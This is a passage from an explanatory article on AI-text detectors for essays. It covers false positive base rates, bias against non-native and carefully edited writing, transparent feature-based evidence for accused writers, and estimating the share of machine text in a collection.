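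Before any test, the odds that an essay is machine-written are 1 to 9. The detector in the first row flags machine essays 56 times as often as human ones, so a flag changes the odds to 56 to 9. If only 2% of the essays were machine-written, the odds after a flag would be 56 to 49, and nearly half of the accused would be innocent. A cap on the false positive rate, as Jabarian and Imas propose, therefore doesn't determine the share of accusations that are wrong.

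A better detector can greatly reduce the share of accused writers who are innocent. *Effects of Generation Model on Detecting AI-generated Essays in a Writing Test* (Zu, Fauss and Li, 2025) compared a detector that used ten linguistic features and a predictability score with a fine-tuned RoBERTa, on short essays from an English proficiency test. When both had trained on essays by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the feature-based detector caught 97% of machine essays and flagged 4.1% of human ones. RoBERTa caught nearly all the machine essays and flagged 0.9% of the human ones. At these rates, among the school's 1,000 essays, 28% of the accused writers would be innocent with the feature-based detector and 7% with RoBERTa.

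These rates hold only for texts like those in the test. In *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026), a simple Czech detector based on word frequencies flagged 1% of human texts from the kinds of publication it had trained on. It also flagged seven of 29 essays (24%) by native speakers aged 16 to 18, and 80% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. If a detector flags 24% of a school's human essays, and one in ten of all the essays is machine-written, more than two-thirds of the accused will be innocent even if the detector catches every machine essay.

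Repeated testing adds to the risk. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays, a student who writes and submits 20 has an 18% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a student whose ordinary style resembles a model's will keep that style. Such a student may get several false flags, which a teacher could easily mistake for mounting evidence.

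### Why careful writers look like machines

A spelling or spacing rule has one right answer, so a person who follows it will spell or space the words the same way as a model that follows it. If a Korean proofreader puts a space before every bound noun, the text will have a spacing ratio of 1, whoever wrote the draft. A detector trained to associate mistakes with people may therefore attribute this correct text to a model.

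Formal training has a similar effect. The researchers in KatFish put commas after connective endings about three times as often as the pupils did, so a detector trained only on the essays would place a researcher closer to the models than to the pupils on this measure. Some practised writers also use em dashes habitually, and one of Freeburg's human essayists used them more than any model in that study.

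Kirichenko gives a more general reason. Strict instructions, a publication's house rules and a website's template limit a writer's choices, which makes human text more like the text people associate with machines. For example, a student who follows the required format for a lab report has little room to vary the writing.

Comparing documents before and after professional editing can test part of this, because the author and content stay the same. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors on 135,389 academic documents by non-native writers, before and after a native English speaker edited them. One of the three works for Wordvice, an editing company. On documents from before ChatGPT, editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6%, but lowered the rate of a neural detector trained on the MAGE benchmark from 16.7% to 7.6%. Another table in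 the study gives somewhat different changes for both detectors, but in the same directions. Editing can therefore raise or lower a writer's risk of being falsely flagged, depending on the detector.

None of the 13 detectors counts commas or word classes. In a sample of 6,000 documents, editing hardly changed two common features, as average sentence length fell from 24.4 words to 23.5 and the share of distinct words rose from 0.407 to 0.412. Editing would therefore barely change the score from a detector that used only these features, but it would probably change the score from one that counted grammatical errors.

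### Writers in a second language

The best-known evidence of bias dates from early 2023. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese education forum. On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones.

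The two groups differed in age and task as well as language, so Liang and colleagues also changed the essays' wording. They had ChatGPT give the TOEFL essays a more native-sounding vocabulary, and the false positive rate fell to 11.8%. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the rate rose to 56.7%. The rise could also reflect ChatGPT's editing, but the fall is hard to explain unless the detectors were reacting to a limited vocabulary, which makes text more predictable to a language model.

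All seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, or 20% of them, as machine-written. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged about 3% at most. A second or third detector may repeat the first one's mistake, so a teacher shouldn't treat matching results as separate confirmation.

Liang and colleagues noted that their samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, which was already old. Jiang and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test with 10,000 ChatGPT essays and 10,000 essays by people taking the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. According to Zu and colleagues, the best detector combined linguistic features with a measure of how predictable the text was under GPT-2. It was nearly 100% accurate and showed no evidence of bias against non-native speakers.

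This is the most relevant result for feature-based detection, and it is encouraging. However, the detector had trained on essays from the same test and made almost no errors, so it couldn't make many more for one group than for another. It would make more errors on unfamiliar essays, and the result doesn't show which writers they would affect. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, cites the result as a reason not to overreact to Liang and colleagues' findings. Hao works for ETS, which runs the GRE, and was one of Jiang's co-authors.

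Newer studies find smaller and less consistent differences than Liang and colleagues did. *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American pupils. Twelve gave higher average machine scores to pupils who were still learning English, but the difference was both statistically significant and influential for only four. The most accurate detector, Desklib, showed almost no gap. Non-white learners fared worse than white ones. Pupils from poorer families tended to get lower machine scores than others.

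Other groups have been studied less. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% of posts from general ones. The gap remained when they cut every post to 300 words, but nobody knows which authors were autistic, and few people would use this detector today. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) reports larger gaps between English dialects, but their size is uncertain because the paper calculates precision and recall from human texts alone and doesn't make clear what counts as correct.

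### Would linguistic features have the same bias?

Learners' writing affects detection because their small vocabulary makes the text more predictable, while their grammatical errors make it less so. Al Ali and colleagues found that errors mattered more in Czech, which has complicated word endings. Czech essays by non-native speakers were less predictable than those by native children, the reverse of the English result. Their word-frequency detector flagged 8.7% of the non-native essays and 6.2% of the native ones, but the difference was not significant.

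In a feature-based detector, the weights decide which way the bias goes. Here is an invented learner's essay before and after someone corrects the grammar, with standardised values and a constant of zero:

| Feature | Weight | Value before | Product before | Value after | Product after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical errors | −0.8 | 2.0 | −1.6 | −1.0 | 0.8 |
| Share of distinct words | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
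| Spread of sentence lengths | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.9 | −1.0 | 0.9 |
| Total | | | −1.2 | | 1.2 |

The estimated probability of machine authorship rises from 0.23 to 0.77, so this detector would clear a learner who leaves mistakes in and accuse one who corrects them. A Korean detector that treats irregular spacing as a sign of human writing should behave similarly, though nobody seems to have tested one on learners of Korean.

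The vocabulary weight is positive here, as it would be for Kendro and colleagues' essays. The weight would be negative on data where machine text has the poorer vocabulary, and a learner's limited vocabulary would then count as a sign of machine writing.

ZipPy, one of the 16 detectors in the school-essay study, scores a text by how well it compresses, a measure that some feature-based detectors also use. It gave English learners' essays clearly higher machine scores than other pupils' essays. But its AUROC on a benchmark of similar essays was only 0.262, so it usually rated human essays as more machine-like than machine-written ones. If a developer corrected this by reversing the score, the bias would also reverse, and the learners' essays would score as more human than other pupils' essays.

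### An accusation over one dash

On 17 May 2026, Nike posted a short message celebrating the tennis player Jannik Sinner. It ended: "This isn't just history — it's his story in the making." Drucker reports that many social media users accused the company of using AI because of the dash.

The post is too short for its dash rate to mean anything. It has one dash in 31 words, or 32 per 1,000, which is about three times GPT-4.1's average and far above any human essay in Freeburg's comparison. Without that dash, the rate would be zero. The contrast between "just history" and "his story" may have added to the suspicion, but advertising has long used puns like this.

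Drucker's article doesn't establish whether a copywriter, a language model or both wrote the post, and its punctuation can't show which. In the article, the computer scientist Mustafa Ocal sympathises with writers who complain that AI copied the em dash from them, and mentions a colleague who refuses to give it up. Nike can easily survive an accusation of using AI, but a student or freelance writer has more to lose and fewer ways to respond.

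### Can the accused answer the evidence?

The best argument for linguistic features is that an accused writer can see the evidence and dispute it. Plagiarism software identifies the copied source so that anyone can compare the two texts, but Chambers and Kelley note that AI detectors can't cite evidence of this kind. A student told only that an essay is "97% AI" has no evidence to check. If the detector reports a space before 49 of 50 bound nouns, the student can recount them, name the proofreader who corrected the essay, or produce older essays with the same ratio. Zu and colleagues found RoBERTa more accurate than features, but they acknowledge that its opacity is a problem when a false accusation could do serious harm.

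Being able to see the reason for an accusation is a real advantage, but it doesn't make the reason a good one. The student may agree that the count is correct and still be innocent. The strength of the evidence depends on how many innocent people in the same class would have a similar count, and estimating that requires essays from people like them. A specific reason may also persuade a disciplinary panel more than a bare score would, even when it is no better as evidence.

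The label on a feature can also be wrong. One feature in Kirichenko's Russian classifier was supposed to measure the average similarity between neighbouring sentences, but the program used the standard deviation of those similarities instead. An accused writer who was given the label would have disputed a quantity at the hearing that the classifier never used. Kirichenko found the error by tracing some strange verdicts back through the code, which few accused writers could do.

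Kirichenko concludes that none of the four methods studied should be the sole basis for an accusation, and adds that it is harder for people to prove they wrote something than for others to question it. Hao writes that no detector can give definitive proof, and suggests other evidence. A keystroke log shows the pauses and revisions of someone composing a text, which are largely missing when someone pastes or retypes a finished essay. Teachers can also compare homework with writing done in class.

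For tests with a few fixed questions, Hao and a colleague developed a method that works more like plagiarism detection. They generate many machine essays for each question, perhaps 200, and look for long passages that a submitted essay shares with them. A writer can inspect the matching passages. The method isn't practical when the questions are open-ended or keep changing.

### Estimating the share in a collection

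A detector that is too unreliable to judge one essay can still help to estimate how many essays in a large collection are machine-written. The share of texts that it flags, r, comes from two groups:

r = q × d + (1 − q) × f

Here q is the unknown share of machine text, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. Solving for q gives:

q = (r − f) / (d − f)

Suppose the detector with a 56% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate flags 650 of 10,000 essays. Then q = (0.065 − 0.01) / (0.56 − 0.01) = 0.10, so about 1,000 essays are machine-written. The margin of error from sampling is about plus or minus one percentage point. The 650 flagged essays include about 90 by innocent writers, and the calculation can't identify which ones. A university could use the estimate to decide whether to change its assignments without accusing anyone.

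Even the em dash rule can work this way. With the medical papers' rates, it would flag about 21% of the collection and give the same estimate of 10%, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. More texts would narrow that margin.

More texts can't correct a wrong value of f, however. Suppose people start to use em dashes slightly more often, so that 22% of human texts contain one instead of 19.9%. The formula would then give an estimate of 17% machine-written text for a collection that contained none. The stronger detector is less affected by such errors. If its false positive rate were really 2% instead of 1%, the estimate for the same collection would be about 2%. A similar change in human writing caused errors in the word-frequency method that Ren and colleagues tried on pre-ChatGPT abstracts. The safest check is to run the detector on recent texts by the same kinds of writers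 on similar tasks, such as essays that students write under supervision.
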